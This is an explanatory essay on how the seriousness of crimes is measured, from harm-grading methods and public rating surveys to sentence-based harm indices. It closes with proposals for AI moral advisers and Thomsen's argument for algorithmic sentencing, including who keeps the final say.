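# Using AI to weigh the seriousness of crimes and harmful acts, and whether humans should have the final say

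## What does it mean to give a crime a moral weight?

The seriousness of a crime is how grave a wrong it is. Lawyers and philosophers usually take it to combine the harm done with the offender's culpability, which is how far the offender is to blame, given their intention, knowledge and mental capacity and the pressure on them. A moral weight is a rank or number that expresses how serious an act is relative to others. Judges compare crimes in this way when they pass sentence, mostly without writing a number down. Some people now propose that artificial intelligence (AI) should do it too, either to advise individuals and courts or to decide in a judge's place.

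One man robs a stranger of 50 dollars at knifepoint one night. Another cheats a pensioner out of all her savings by persuading her to invest in a company that does not exist. Many people would call the robbery worse because of the knife, but many others would call the fraud worse because the robbery victim can replace 50 dollars, while the pensioner may be poor for the rest of her life.

People disagree about which of two crimes is more serious even when the sums are equal. In *An Eye for an Eye in the Electronic Age*, Rebovich and Kane (2002) report a telephone survey of 1,169 Americans that began in January 1999. Interviewers asked respondents to compare a $100 theft on the street with a contractor defrauding someone of $100. The fraud was more serious to 44% of respondents and the theft to 38%, while 18% called them equal. When the interviewers replaced the contractor with a bank teller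 who embezzled the money, 56% thought the white-collar crime was worse and 27% the street crime. Respondents seem to have reacted more to the breach of trust than to the money.

A court with the robber and the fraudster before it has to settle four questions about each. It decides whether the person did it, based on witnesses, documents and other evidence. It judges how serious the act was by taking the facts as proven and comparing the act with other wrongs. It also decides what punishment fits and predicts whether the person will do it again.

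The punishment people think a crime deserves can differ from the punishment they expect courts to impose. Rebovich and Kane's respondents also compared a robber and a fraudster who had each taken 1,000 dollars. 31% said the fraudster deserved the heavier punishment, slightly over 30% said the robber did, and 38% wanted equal severity, but only 16% expected the courts to punish the fraudster more.

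People most easily confuse the seriousness of a crime with the forecast of what the offender will do next, because both can lengthen a sentence. A risk score predicts whether a person will reoffend or miss court, and does not measure how wrong the crime was. A seventy-year-old first-time fraudster may be very unlikely to offend again and still have ruined someone, while a teenager who shoplifts every week is almost certain to do it again, though each theft is minor.

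The legal theorist Andrew von Hirsch argues in *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing* that punishment expresses blame. A fine and a tax both take money, but only the fine conveys disapproval. Suppose A and B commit equally serious crimes and a court gives B a longer sentence because B seems likelier to reoffend. The longer sentence treats B as more to blame than A, although their conduct was equally blameworthy. Someone can accept this argument and still want dangerous people held longer, and von Hirsch discusses a compromise that allows modest departures from proportionate sentences for such reasons. Even then, the extra months serve to protect the public and don't reflect greater blame.

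Courts sometimes mix reasons about a crime's seriousness with reasons about preventing future crimes. In 1989, Sweden's Supreme Court counted the spread of robberies by young people towards the "penal value" of a single robbery. Asp and von Hirsch (1999) criticise this decision in *Straffvärde*, an article on the Swedish concept of penal value. They argue that seriousness concerns only what has happened and prevention only what may happen, so a judge who adds the two together is adding things that have no common unit.

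### Harm and culpability

Sentencing rules also use the two-part account of seriousness. Under the Swedish criminal code, judges consider the harm, violation or danger that an act involved and the offender's intentions, insight and motives. In England and Wales, the Sentencing Council's *Robbery Definitive Guideline* requires the court to begin by assessing culpability and harm, using only the factors in the guideline's tables. In a Court of Appeal case reported by Crimeline (2019), the offender had used an ice pick in a robbery on commercial premises. The weapon put the case in the highest band of culpability, and the injury to the victim and the damage to the business put it in the second category of harm. Together, these gave a starting point of five years within a range of four to six.

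Looking up the five years is mechanical, but deciding that the harm was "sufficient" for category 2 takes judgment. Scholars have done a good deal of work to make that judgment less impressionistic. The best-known attempt is a method that von Hirsch and the Swedish criminal lawyer Nils Jareborg published in 1991. Burton (2007) sets out its steps in *Criminalisation*.

The assessor first asks which of four interests the crime affects: physical integrity, material support and amenity, freedom from humiliation, or privacy and autonomy. For each affected interest, the assessor estimates how far the crime would set back the living standard of a typical victim in a typical case. "Living standard" means the means and capabilities, economic or not, that ordinarily help someone to live well. The assessor considers a period of about a year, because most crimes would seem too serious if judged over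 a day and too minor if judged over a decade. Finally, the assessor converts the level of living standard that the crime intrudes on into a grade of harm.

| Grade of harm | Level the crime intrudes on | What that level means |
|---|---|---|
| I, grave | Subsistence | Survival, with basic physical, mental and social functioning |
| II, serious | Minimal well-being | A minimum of comfort and dignity |
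| III, upper-intermediate | Adequate well-being | A life that is not deprived |
| IV, lower-intermediate | Enhanced well-being | A quality of life significantly above adequate |
| V, lesser | None, or only marginally | |

Von Hirsch and Jareborg rated the harms of crimes on a four-level scale. They rated the humiliation in rape as an intrusion on minimal well-being. They put the loss of privacy in a burglary with ransacking at the same level, but rated it two levels milder when the burglary leaves the home mostly undisturbed. An assault that leaves bruises and cuts but no hospital stay may not reach even the mildest level once the assessor looks at the whole year. They used four levels because people can tell four apart, and thought a hundred would give a deceptive sense of precision, which raises the same concern about a machine that scores a crime at 73 out of 100.

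For the opening pair, the method favours the view that the fraud did more harm. Losing fifty dollars has little lasting effect on a person's life, while losing all her savings could push the pensioner below an adequate standard of living, which is grade III, or threaten even minimal comfort, which is grade II. But von Hirsch counts the risk of harm as well as harm itself, so the knife makes the robbery more serious, by an amount that depends on how likely a stabbing was. The result for the fraud also depends on how its "typical victim" is defined. The typical victim of investment fraud in general may lose a tenth of her savings and recover, but the typical victim of fraud that takes everything a pensioner has does not recover. Asp and von Hirsch recommend using several standard cases within each type of crime. This helps, but someone still has to draw the categories, and that choice largely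 determines the result.

Burton gave the method a harder test than its inventors had by applying it to photography without consent. The examples were a child in a park, a topless bather on a beach, filming up skirts in a shopping centre, and photographing a housemate in the shower. All four came out at the mildest level, although Burton's intuition was that the last two were plainly worse. Queensland, New South Wales, New Zealand and Canada all made the shower case a crime. Burton leaves open whether the law reaches too far or the scale was misread. The second explanation seems more likely for the shower case, because judging harm over a year understates a brief, intense humiliation and misses the wrong done to a victim who has a normal year because they never learn of the photograph.

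The method also needs an identifiable individual victim, which tax fraud and pollution often lack. In *A Framework to Assess the Harms of Crimes*, Greenfield and Paoli (2013) extend it to businesses, government bodies and the environment, and add reputational damage as a type of harm. They warn that leaving out harms that cannot be counted in effect gives them a weight of zero.

Culpability has had less of this treatment. Criminal law already separates people who act on purpose, knowingly or recklessly from people who are merely negligent, and von Hirsch thinks sentencing could draw on those distinctions more than it does. Culpability also limits which harms count. Asp and von Hirsch exclude harm that the offender could not have foreseen, and they reject reasoning from the worst case. British courts have treated vandalising a telephone box as serious because someone might need it to call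 for help in an emergency. Asp and von Hirsch point out that the same reasoning would make stealing a cycle helmet potentially fatal.

There is no agreed formula for combining harm and culpability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality* treats this as the fundamental difficulty in measuring a wrong, and repeats the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's question of whether it is worse to destroy a city through negligence or to wound one policeman on purpose. The same entry cites evidence that people rank ordinary thefts, assaults and deceptions with surprising consistency, even when the only difference is whether a thief walked into an open garage or broke into a locked house. This agreement is reassuring about crimes that differ in one respect, but Hart's two examples differ in two, as do the robbery and the fraud.

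In such cases, blame may strongly affect how serious a crime seems. In *Violent Street Crime Versus Harmful White-Collar Crime*, Michel (2015) asked 408 people, recruited online, to rate the seriousness of five crimes from 1 to 4. A killing during a robbery averaged 3.91. A mining company that withheld protective equipment and covered up the link between asbestos and lung cancer deaths averaged 3.71, although its conduct plausibly killed more people. Michel suggests that people see malice in the street criminal and only recklessness in the executive. The study cannot confirm this explanation, because most ratings were near the top of a short scale and the vignettes did not hold the harm constant. The gap was much larger when the same respondents chose prison terms on a scale from 0 (none) to 6 (41 years to life), with the killing averaging 4.68 and the asbestos case 1.35.

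### Why a ranking does not fix a sentence

Proportionality is the principle that graver crimes should receive heavier punishment and equally grave crimes equal punishment. Von Hirsch divides it into ordinal proportionality, which requires penalties to reflect the relative seriousness of crimes, and cardinal proportionality, which concerns how severe the whole scale of penalties should be. He thinks desert gives firm guidance on the ranking but much looser guidance on the overall severity. Most people agree that an armed robber deserves substantial punishment, but hardly anyone can say by reflection alone whether that means two years or three.

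Ranking crimes by seriousness doesn't settle how severely to punish each one. Suppose everyone agrees that theft, burglary, robbery and murder rise in seriousness in that order. One country sets the usual sentences at one month, six months, two years and twelve years, and its neighbour doubles every figure. Both sets of sentences follow the ranking, as would any other set that rises at each step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a code whose penalties ran from a 1-dollar to a 100-dollar fine could follow the ranking perfectly, as could one whose penalties ran from 40 to 60 years in prison. Almost nobody would accept a 100-dollar fine for murder or 40 years for littering, so some absolute judgement is also needed.

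The usual solution is to anchor the scale. A legislature fixes the penalties for a few crimes within the range that people find tolerable, and courts place other crimes between them. Courts may know that robbery falls between burglary and murder without knowing how close to burglary it should be, so they also need some sense of how much worse one crime is than the next. The resulting scale is valid only in the jurisdiction that chose the anchors. Von Hirsch accepts this, since he regards the overall level of punishment as partly a convention, but he argues for keeping it moderate because harsher penalties make the law work more as a bare threat and less as a moral appeal. Not all theorists of punishment share his view of what desert can determine. Berman (2020) describes the consensus on proportionality as superficial, with theorists still disputing what seriousness includes and whether any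 absolute judgement is possible.

Asp and von Hirsch show how anchoring sentences to statutory ranges can lead to different punishments for equally serious crimes. The law might punish one type of crime with six months to four years and another with up to four years. A case of each might seem equally serious to a judge, yet the first deserves nine months and the second three when each is compared with others of its own type. They advise the judge to let the difference stand, because comparisons within a type are more reliable than comparisons across types, and to leave the mismatch to the legislature. Comparisons across types, such as robbery against fraud, are where a consistent machine would have the most to offer but also the least reliable basis for its judgments.

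Holmberg, in *Crime Harm Indices*, criticises using the length of prison terms to measure harm. If we infer a crime's seriousness from existing sentences, we cannot then use the result to check whether those sentences were proportionate.

### Three roles for a machine

Two kinds of software could do this work. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions in ordinary language. It can rank the robbery and the fraud, give reasons for the ranking and, on request, supply a number. It can also mix guilt, seriousness, punishment and future risk in one fluent paragraph, so a user has to ask about each separately. A sentencing program takes in the facts of a case and returns a sentence, either as advice or as the decision. Its designers may build it from written rules, from statistics on past sentences or around a language model. To return a sentence, it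 must have anchors, even if nobody chose them deliberately.

How much an AI system's output matters depends on the system's role. It may only give a judge information, such as how courts sentenced two hundred similar robberies or which interests a fraud damaged, without proposing anything for the case at hand. The judge is then the final arbiter, the person or system whose judgement settles the matter, subject only to appeal. But whoever decided which robberies count as similar has still influenced the result.

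When a machine recommends an answer, such as grade II harm and four years in prison, a human judge may reject it. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an override. The judge formally has the final say, but has it in name only if they lack the time, information or standing to disagree, or sign each recommendation without reading it.

When the machine decides, its output is the sentence and it is the final arbiter, but how final depends on the kind of appeal available. A human court that checks only for procedural errors will leave the machine's assessment of the crime's seriousness in place. If any defendant can have a human judge weigh the case afresh just by asking, the machine's assessment is final only for those who do not ask.

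Outside court, nobody enforces the answer, so a person who asks a language model whether they have wronged a friend still makes the final decision about what to do, however much they defer to the reply.

One system can have different roles on different questions. A court could let a program inform it about the risk of reoffending and recommend a grade of harm, while the judge alone sets the sentence. Or a legislature could set the anchors itself and leave only the ranking to a machine. The machine might then make the final decision on whether the fraud was worse than the robbery, but it would not decide how harshly the country punishes either.

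## How have people put numbers on the seriousness of crimes?

A program that returns a prison sentence in months has to start from numbers that measure the seriousness of crimes. Criminologists get these numbers either by asking the public how much worse one crime is than another or by working backwards from the length of prison sentences.

The best-known attempt of the first kind is the index that the criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang published in 1964 in *The Measurement of Delinquency*. The FBI's crime index added up police reports of seven types of offence, from homicide to car theft, so a hundred extra pickpocketings raised it as much as a hundred extra murders. Sellin and Wolfgang wanted an index in which the murders would count for more.

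### The Sellin-Wolfgang index

Sellin and Wolfgang drew 141 offences from the Philadelphia police's crime code and described each in a sentence. Nearly 800 university students, police officers and juvenile court judges rated how serious the offences were. Students at the University of Pennsylvania then rated a shorter list, and their ratings became the basis of the index. The researchers used magnitude estimation, a technique the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had used to study how the strength of a sensation, such as loudness, grows with its physical cause.

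In magnitude estimation, raters see one example with a number already assigned and score every other item in proportion to it. Akman, Normandeau and Turner (1967), in *The Measurement of Delinquency in Canada*, repeated the exercise with 2,745 Canadians, most of them students, and printed the instructions. The example was a man who steals an unlocked car and abandons it undamaged, and its score was set at 10. Raters gave 20 to an offence they thought twice as serious and 5 to one they thought half as serious. Raters could use fractions and numbers as large as they liked, but not zero.

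The researchers averaged the answers with the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n answers. This suits ratios, because one rater's 20 and another's 5 average out at 10, and a single answer of 5,000 distorts the result much less than it would an ordinary average. The Canadian students' averages were 48 for an assault that put the victim in hospital, 81 for a forcible rape and 188 for a fatal assault.

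Stevens held that sensations follow a power law, and Sellin and Wolfgang's successors applied the same law to crime:

perceived seriousness = k × quantity^n

The constant k only sets the units, while the exponent n determines how fast seriousness grows. If n were 1, stealing twice as much would be twice as serious, but for stolen money n is far below 1. The Canadian students gave a theft of $5 a score of 5.7 and a theft of $5,000 a score of 35.6, so a sum a thousand times larger was only about six times as serious. Their five theft scores fit an exponent of about 0.26, which means a theft must be about 14 times as large to be twice as serious. Seriousness rose more slowly in Philadelphia, where the slope Akman and colleagues report between the two cities' theft ratings implies an exponent of roughly 0.2. With that exponent, a theft must be about thirty times as large to be twice as serious.

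Crimes involving money, such as theft, are also the only ones for which anyone can check the law directly, because there is no unit like the dollar for measuring the size of a crime such as rape.

To score a real incident, a user of the index breaks it into components, looks up the points for each and adds them. These are some of the Philadelphia weights:

| Component | Points |
|---|---|
| Victim dies | 26 |
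| Victim needs a hospital stay | 7 |
| A doctor treats the victim and sends them home | 4 |
| Minor injury | 1 |
| Threat with a weapon, in a robbery | 4 |
| Verbal threat, in a robbery | 2 |
| Forced entry to a building | 1 |
| Theft of $50 | 2 |
| Theft of $1,000 | 3 |
| Theft of $5,000 | 4 |

Suppose a man points a gun at a shopkeeper, takes $1,000 and hits him hard enough that he needs a doctor but not a hospital stay. The robbery scores 4 for the weapon, 3 for the money and 4 for the injury, for a total of 11. The total would be 14 if the shopkeeper needed a hospital stay and 33 if he died.

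Under the same weights, the $50 robbery at knifepoint scores 6. The fraud on the pensioner scores 4 if the savings came to $5,000 and we treat it as a theft of that sum. The fraud seemed more serious under von Hirsch and Jareborg's living-standard method, but in the Sellin-Wolfgang index a hundred times as much money adds only two points, regardless of who loses it.

### Asking sixty thousand people

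In 1977 Wolfgang and his colleagues extended the method from students, police officers and judges to a national sample of the public. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics published the results in 1985 as *The National Survey of Crime Severity*. Interviewers questioned 60,000 people aged 18 or over, who each rated 25 crimes relative to a bicycle theft with a score of 10. The questionnaire had twelve versions, together covering 204 items, all illegal in at least one state. The researchers then rescaled the answers so that stealing one dollar scored 1.

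| Offence | Score |
|---|---|
| A bomb in a public building kills 20 people | 72.1 |
| A parent beats a young child to death | 47.8 |
| A factory knowingly pollutes a city's water and 20 people die | 39.1 |
| Someone intentionally injures a victim, who dies | 35.6 |
| Someone runs a narcotics ring | 33.8 |
| An armed robber takes $10 at gunpoint and hurts nobody | 9.4 |
| A burglar takes $100 from a home | 3.1 |
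| Someone smokes marijuana | 1.4 |
| A child under 16 plays truant | 0.2 |

The theft scores again rise slowly with the value of the property stolen. Stealing property worth $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000 from outside a building scored 1.7, 3.6, 6.9 and 10.9. These scores give an overall exponent of about 0.27, close to the Canadian figure, although the growth slows at the top. The first tenfold increase in value roughly doubles the score, and the last multiplies it by 1.6.

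Some of the other scores are hard to defend. Arson that did $100,000 of damage scored 24.9, while arson that did $500,000 scored 22.3. A bomb that slightly injured one person scored higher than a bomb that slightly injured twenty. The Bureau of Justice Statistics says such reversals arose because nobody saw all 204 items, so the people who rated one bomb may never have compared it with the other. This is plausible, but if so, small differences between scores carry little information.

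The wording of a scenario also affects its score. A robbery in which the victim "is injured but not hospitalized" scored 4.4, lower than the 5.1 for a robbery in which the robber used force to take $10 and hurt nobody. The first description didn't mention a weapon or a sum, so respondents may have pictured something minor. *Offense seriousness scaling* (1993) argues more generally that surveys of this type will produce the wrong weights if the researcher leaves a crucial feature out of the scenario.

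It is also unclear what the respondents were rating. Sellin and Wolfgang meant their scale to measure the harm of an event and left the offender's blame to the courts. Yet a man who fatally stabs his wife scored 39.2 and a woman who fatally stabs her husband 27.9. The harm is one death in both cases, so respondents must have been reacting to something else, perhaps a guess about who had been violent before. According to *Measuring the public's perceptions of crime seriousness* (2025), which reviews past research and develops a new scale in the *Journal of Criminology*, researchers have traditionally asked about harmfulness and wrongfulness but have often failed to combine them systematically with intent. When respondents give a single number for "seriousness", they have to combine these factors themselves, and nobody can tell from the number how they did it.

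### Taking the weights from sentences

In 1938, Sellin proposed an easier source of numbers, which was to classify crimes by the severity of their legal penalties. By the 1960s, he and Wolfgang wanted to use ratings instead. British criminologists have since gone back to penalties.

Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud published the Cambridge Crime Harm Index in 2016. It weights each offence by its starting point, the sentence a court in England and Wales begins with before adjusting for the particular case. According to the Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the Crime Harm Index?*, the first version scored around 700 offences by converting each starting point into days of imprisonment. Homicide starts at 15 years, so it scores 15 × 365, or 5,475. Fines and community sentences need a separate conversion into days. The index uses starting points rather than average sentences because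 averages partly reflect offenders' previous convictions. A burglar may get a longer sentence for a tenth conviction even though the victim lost no more than the first victim did.

Other indices do use average sentences. The Police Foundation (2017) gives an example with two invented towns of equal size. One night the police in town A record a burglary, two assaults causing actual bodily harm, a stolen car and a threat to kill. In town B they record a robbery, an arson, a pickpocketing and two cases of shoplifting. A simple count gives five crimes in each town. The table shows each town's total sentence-based score and, for comparison, the total for the closest matches from the American survey. A homicide would have a sentence-based score of 7,979.

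| | Sentence-based score | American survey score |
|---|---|---|
| **Town A** | | |
| Burglary | 438 | 3.1 |
| Two assaults | 2 × 127 | 2 × 7.3 |
| Stolen car | 34 | 4.4 |
| Threat to kill | 280 | 9.3 |
| Total | 1,006 | 31.4 |
| **Town B** | | |
| Robbery | 746 | 9.4 |
| Arson | 439 | 12.7 |
| Pickpocketing | 86 | 3.3 |
| Two shopliftings | 2 × 13 | 2 × 2.2 |
| Total | 1,297 | 29.8 |

Town B had the worse night by nearly 30% when measured by sentences, but town A's was slightly worse when measured by the survey scores. The survey result depends on my matching the crimes to a $100 burglary, a $10 robbery at gunpoint and a fire that did $10,000 of damage. If the fire had done $100,000 of damage, town B would again have had a much worse night.

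EMPAC (2018), a policing research collaboration in the East Midlands of England, noted that several police forces there had begun using severity indices to allocate resources before anyone had evaluated whether the indices were valid for that purpose.

The weights may hardly matter for national trends. The criminologist Alfred Blumstein applied Sellin-Wolfgang weights to the FBI's figures for 1960 to 1972. The weighted and unweighted indexes had a correlation of 0.9994, because property crimes are so numerous that they dominate both. Stanley Turner, who had worked on the Canadian study, replied that most decisions in criminal justice concern individuals. A national total doesn't help a prosecutor choose which of two defendants to pursue or a judge decide a sentence.

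### Do people agree on more than the order?

Groups of people agree closely on which crimes are worse. In a 1974 survey of 200 adults in Baltimore, Peter Rossi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between the average ratings of black and white respondents and 0.94 between those of men and women, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But averaging hides individual differences. When Rossi's team compared each respondent with the average of the whole sample, the typical correlation was only 0.54. Individual correlations ranged from 0.86 down to −0.78, which means at least one person tended to give higher ratings to the crimes that the sample as a whole considered less serious.

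For their 2007 article *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, the legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist Robert Kurzban asked people to put 24 short descriptions of crimes in order of the punishment deserved, and found that nearly everyone produced much the same order. They think people share detailed intuitions about a core of wrongs: physical aggression, taking without consent and deception in exchanges. Outside that core they found much less agreement. Donald Braman, Dan Kahan and David Hoffman reply in *Some Realism About Punishment Naturalism* that people's views of wrongdoing depend on social meanings, which differ between cultural groups. People who agree that unjustified violence is wrong may still disagree about whether a particular killing was self-defence.

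Gottfredson (1981), in *Exploring the Dimensions of Judged Offense Seriousness*, offers some support for both sides. He analysed ratings of 162 offences by 1,024 students. Armed robbery of a person and selling heroin had almost the same average rating, at 1.08 and 1.00 on his rescaled measure, but the spread of ratings for selling heroin was 70% wider. Ratings also varied widely for an employer refusing to hire someone because of race.

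People agree less about the ratios between crimes' seriousness than about their order. In a study of 933 students, juvenile detainees and adult prisoners, the criminologist Robert Figlio found that all three groups ranked offences similarly, agreed less about the distances between them and agreed little about the absolute amount of harm. The Canadian results show that groups' scores can correlate highly even when their ratios differ. Akman and colleagues compared groups by the slope of their scores on logarithmic scales, where a slope of 1 means identical ratios. Measured against the national student scores, the slope was 1.28 for French-speaking judges and 0.93 for English-speaking judges. A slope of 1.28 means that when the students' scores rose tenfold, the French-speaking judges' scores rose about nineteenfold (10^1.28), not nearly thirteenfold as the article states. The students rated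 a fatal assault about 18 times as serious as taking a car and leaving it undamaged. The two slopes imply a ratio of about 15 for the English-speaking judges and 40 for the French-speaking judges.

The choice of method changes the ratios even more. Here is how many of each lesser crime it takes to equal one homicide:

| Crime | By average sentences in England and Wales | By the American survey |
|---|---|---|
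| Robbery | 11 | 4 |
| Pickpocketing | 93 | 11 |
| Shoplifting | 614 | 16 |

The order is the same in both columns. The comparison is rough, since the sources are forty years apart and from different continents, and the survey's thefts involved only $10. Even so, hardly anyone would accept that sixteen people each shoplifting $10 of goods is as bad as a killing. The survey ratios may reflect how people use numbers in an interview more than how they would trade off one crime against another.

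### Is the seriousness of two crimes the sum of each?

Both the Sellin-Wolfgang index and the harm indices assume that seriousness can be added up. Ken Pease and colleagues tested this in 1974 by asking 286 people how serious two offences of the same type were compared with one. Only 32% said twice as serious, while 48% said less than twice and 20% said more. In a second study, with 222 people, 75% said less than twice. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics report, these percentages do not show how large the errors from adding are, and a study by Charles Wellford and Michael Wiatrowski is better evidence. In that study, 118 Florida students rated complex crimes as a whole and also rated their parts. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.97.

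Even with that correlation, the sum can be far off for a single crime. One of the twenty crimes in the Florida study scored 16.3 when students rated it as a whole and 37.3 when the researchers added up the scores for its parts. If a court relied on the sum, an error of that size could more than double a sentence.

The national survey also contains evidence against simple addition. A bomb that killed one person scored 43.9 and one that killed twenty scored 72.1, only 1.6 times as much. Adding the scores for twenty separate killings, at 35.6 each, would give 712. The first death had probably already taken respondents near the top of the range of numbers they were comfortable using, since they surely did not think the other nineteen victims mattered so little.

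How much the sum stolen adds to a crime's rated seriousness depends on what else happens. Raising the sum from $10 to $1,000 added 5.2 points to a theft from outside a building, but only 0.3 to a robbery at gunpoint in which nobody was hurt. Stephen Gottfredson, Kathy Young and William Laufer found the same pattern with 159 students. The more violent the crime, the less the sum mattered, and it made almost no difference in a robbery that ended in death. An index could account for this by giving each combination of features its own weight, but that would take far more ratings than weighting each feature separately.

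### Crimes without a victim

According to *Towards the Measurement of Criminality in Canada* (Akman, Normandeau and colleagues, 1968), the Sellin-Wolfgang index excludes offences to which the victim consents, conspiracies, attempts that cause no injury or loss, and offences that come to light mainly through police activity. The last exclusion makes sense for an index of crime trends, because a police force that searches twice as many people for drugs will record more drug crime even if nobody's habits have changed. But it also means that someone weighing a single case of this kind can't get a score from the index.

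The national survey did ask about such offences. Using heroin scored 6.5, about the same as stealing $1,000 of goods from an unlocked car. Prostitution scored 2.1 and "a homosexual act" between willing partners scored 1.3, both higher than being drunk in public. These scores measure how strongly people disapproved of the acts in 1977, which doesn't establish whether the acts wronged anyone.

Magnitude estimation also works poorly for people who see nothing wrong with an act. Their true rating is zero, but a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, however high the other ratings are. The Canadian instructions avoided this problem by forbidding zeros, which forced these raters to express some disapproval. Collins (1988), in *Some Cautionary Notes on the Use of the Sellin-Wolfgang Index of Crime Seriousness*, calls for a standard way of dealing with zeros. Any such rule affects contested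 offences most, because offences like those involving marijuana will get many more zeros than burglary.

### Using sentences to judge sentences

Holmberg's objection that harm indices are circular applies only to some uses. A police chief who uses an index to compare two towns is not judging sentences, so the comparison is not circular, although any mistakes the courts have made will affect it. An index built from starting points can also help identify a judge who sentences far above or below them without good reason.

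The index cannot show that a starting point is wrong. Suppose the starting point for defrauding pensioners is much too low. The index will then give these frauds few days, and the short sentences that follow will look proportionate. If the authorities later double the starting point, the measured harm from these frauds will double even if pensioners' losses have not changed. A sentencing program trained on past sentences and then tested against them would have the same problem.

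Public ratings offer a partly independent check on court sentences, though people also learn what is serious from what the law punishes heavily. Respondents in the national survey rated the factory pollution that killed twenty people at 39.1, slightly above intentionally inflicting a fatal injury, at 35.6. If courts punish such polluters far more lightly than intentional killers, the difference is at least a reason to re-examine the sentences. But a high rating doesn't always mean that the public wants a heavy sentence, as Michel's asbestos case showed.

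## How would a machine judge from stated moral principles?

If past sentences may be unjust, a designer can instead write down moral principles and build a machine that applies them. This is called the top-down approach. In the bottom-up approach, the machine learns from people's judgements about cases. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) surveys both and proposes a hybrid, using the allocation of donor kidneys as a test case.

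Someone has to supply the principles. It could be the person who wants advice, specialists in the ethics of punishment, or the company that makes the machine.

### The user's own principles

In 2015, the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed a program that asks users to rank a broad list of values by importance and recommends whatever fits the ranking best. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) developed the idea, using as its model the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can keep them all in mind at once, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, which has the same verdict for everybody, the artificial adviser applies the user's own principles, so its advice always has the form "if these are your principles,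 you ought to do this".

The adviser gathers facts about the situation, keeps the ones that matter under the user's principles, and ranks the options by how well they comply. In one of Giubilini and Savulescu's examples, a person wants to recycle an empty cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the rubbish in the nearest bin goes. Users who can't state their principles could answer questions about particular cases, and the adviser would work out rules from their answers. Someone who just wants to be a good Catholic could pick a version that Catholic experts helped program.

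A machine that judges from a user's stated principles could help a good deal with facts and consistency, but the moral weights still come from the user. Suppose a man ranks honesty above loyalty and asks which was worse: telling a friend a small lie about why he missed a party, or dropping the friend when he lost his job. The lie breaches the higher value, yet most people would think the desertion worse. To reach that answer, the program needs a measure of how much more honesty matters than loyalty and how badly each act breached them. A ranking doesn't include this, so the man has to supply numbers, as the raters in the Sellin-Wolfgang studies did. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* adds that people's values often change and that people may not recognise all of them.

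An adviser that accepts any principles would also serve a psychopath, so Giubilini and Savulescu want experts to build in "moral filters", which might, for example, stop it from advising about killing or stealing. They accept that it would then be unreliable when killing or stealing is justified, but reply that such situations are very rare. That is true of everyday life, but criminal courts regularly hear defendants who say they killed in self-defence, so an adviser with this filter would be least useful for judging some of the gravest acts.

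Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, think these advisers leave the user too passive. The user picks some values and then accepts or rejects the result, without having to understand how one led to the other. They also doubt that people will question their own values once a machine that seems reliable is applying them.

In their own design, the user proposes a judgement and the assistant asks whether it rests on a false factual claim, uses an unclear concept, contains a fallacy or conflicts with a principle the user applied elsewhere. The assistant might also warn that the user has slept badly or hasn't eaten. It doesn't give a verdict, and the user always makes the final decision. *Rage against the authority machines* also favours this design, because it seems more likely to help people grow morally.

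In a courtroom, such an assistant could prompt a judge to explain why a broken wrist counted as serious harm last month but doesn't today. It couldn't set the sentence, but its designers would still have some influence. Lara and Deckers want algorithms that prevent bias towards particular values, but designers who program the assistant to check whether the judge has considered the victim's age are already treating age as relevant.

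### Thomsen's sentencing program

A court can't let every judge choose different principles if it wants equally serious crimes to receive equal punishment. The philosopher Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, considers a program that would apply one theory of just sentencing to everyone. Its output, such as four months in prison, would ordinarily be the sentence. His argument has five premises:

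1. A properly designed program will come closer to the just sentence than human judges do.
2. We have a moral reason to use whichever method comes closest to the just sentence.
3. So we have a moral reason to use the program.
4. We ought to use the method that the balance of reasons favours.
5. If there is a reason for a method and all else is equal, the balance of reasons favours it.

He concludes that, all else being equal, we ought to use a properly designed program. This follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them or show that all else is not equal.

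Anyone who believes a sentence can be just will find it hard to reject premise 2. Some people deny this because they believe ethics has no right answers. Thomsen replies that, if so, judges could not deliver just sentences either, and nobody could call the program morally wrong.

The argument depends mainly on premise 1. Thomsen points out that people are bad at weighing many factors at once, and that they take mental shortcuts and find reasons for the result afterwards. A program can weigh as many factors as its designers like, including factors whose importance depends on other factors. For instance, it could give the sum stolen less weight as a robbery becomes more violent, as American students did when they rated crimes.

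He answers the objection that every case is unique by arguing that hardly any of a case's features matter. A theory of just sentencing identifies the relevant ones, which don't include details such as the offender's hair colour. If the theory includes mitigating circumstances but nobody can list them all, a judge can tell the program whether there are any, and the program can reduce the sentence.

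Thomsen would not train the program on past sentences, because he thinks courts punish too harshly, often dramatically so, and training would only reproduce that harshness more consistently. The designers would need a theory of just sentencing to select only the just sentences for training, so they might as well program the theory directly.

Under his program, prosecutors still choose the charge, which can greatly change the sentence when the same conduct fits several offences, and judges still decide matters such as mitigation. *Beyond black boxes and biases* (2025) proposes a separate AI system for each sentencing factor, so that judges can check each assessment and still make the decision themselves. It uses Indonesia's guidelines for corruption offences as its case study.

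The more a program relies on judges for its inputs, the more their disagreements affect its output. Suppose a program takes a third off a six-year sentence for mitigation. If one judge thinks a robber's addiction is mitigating and another doesn't, the program gives the robber four years in the first judge's courtroom and six in the second's.

Critics also say that such programs invade privacy, hide their reasoning and discriminate. Thomsen gives much the same reply to each objection, that judges who applied the same theory would have the same problem. A program needs no more data than a judge does. A theory that is too complicated to follow is just as complicated when a judge applies it, and the public can at least inspect the program's code. If the theory counts previous convictions, and police arrest members of a minority more often, both the judge and the program will punish that minority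 more. This seems right about a judge who applies the theory strictly, but a real judge can also notice that a record reflects heavy policing and give it less weight.

### How far do judges miss the just sentence?

Nobody can directly measure how far judges' sentences are from the just ones, because there is no agreed list of just sentences. But researchers can measure how much judges differ from one another. If two judges give different sentences for the same crime on the same facts, at most one of them is exactly right.

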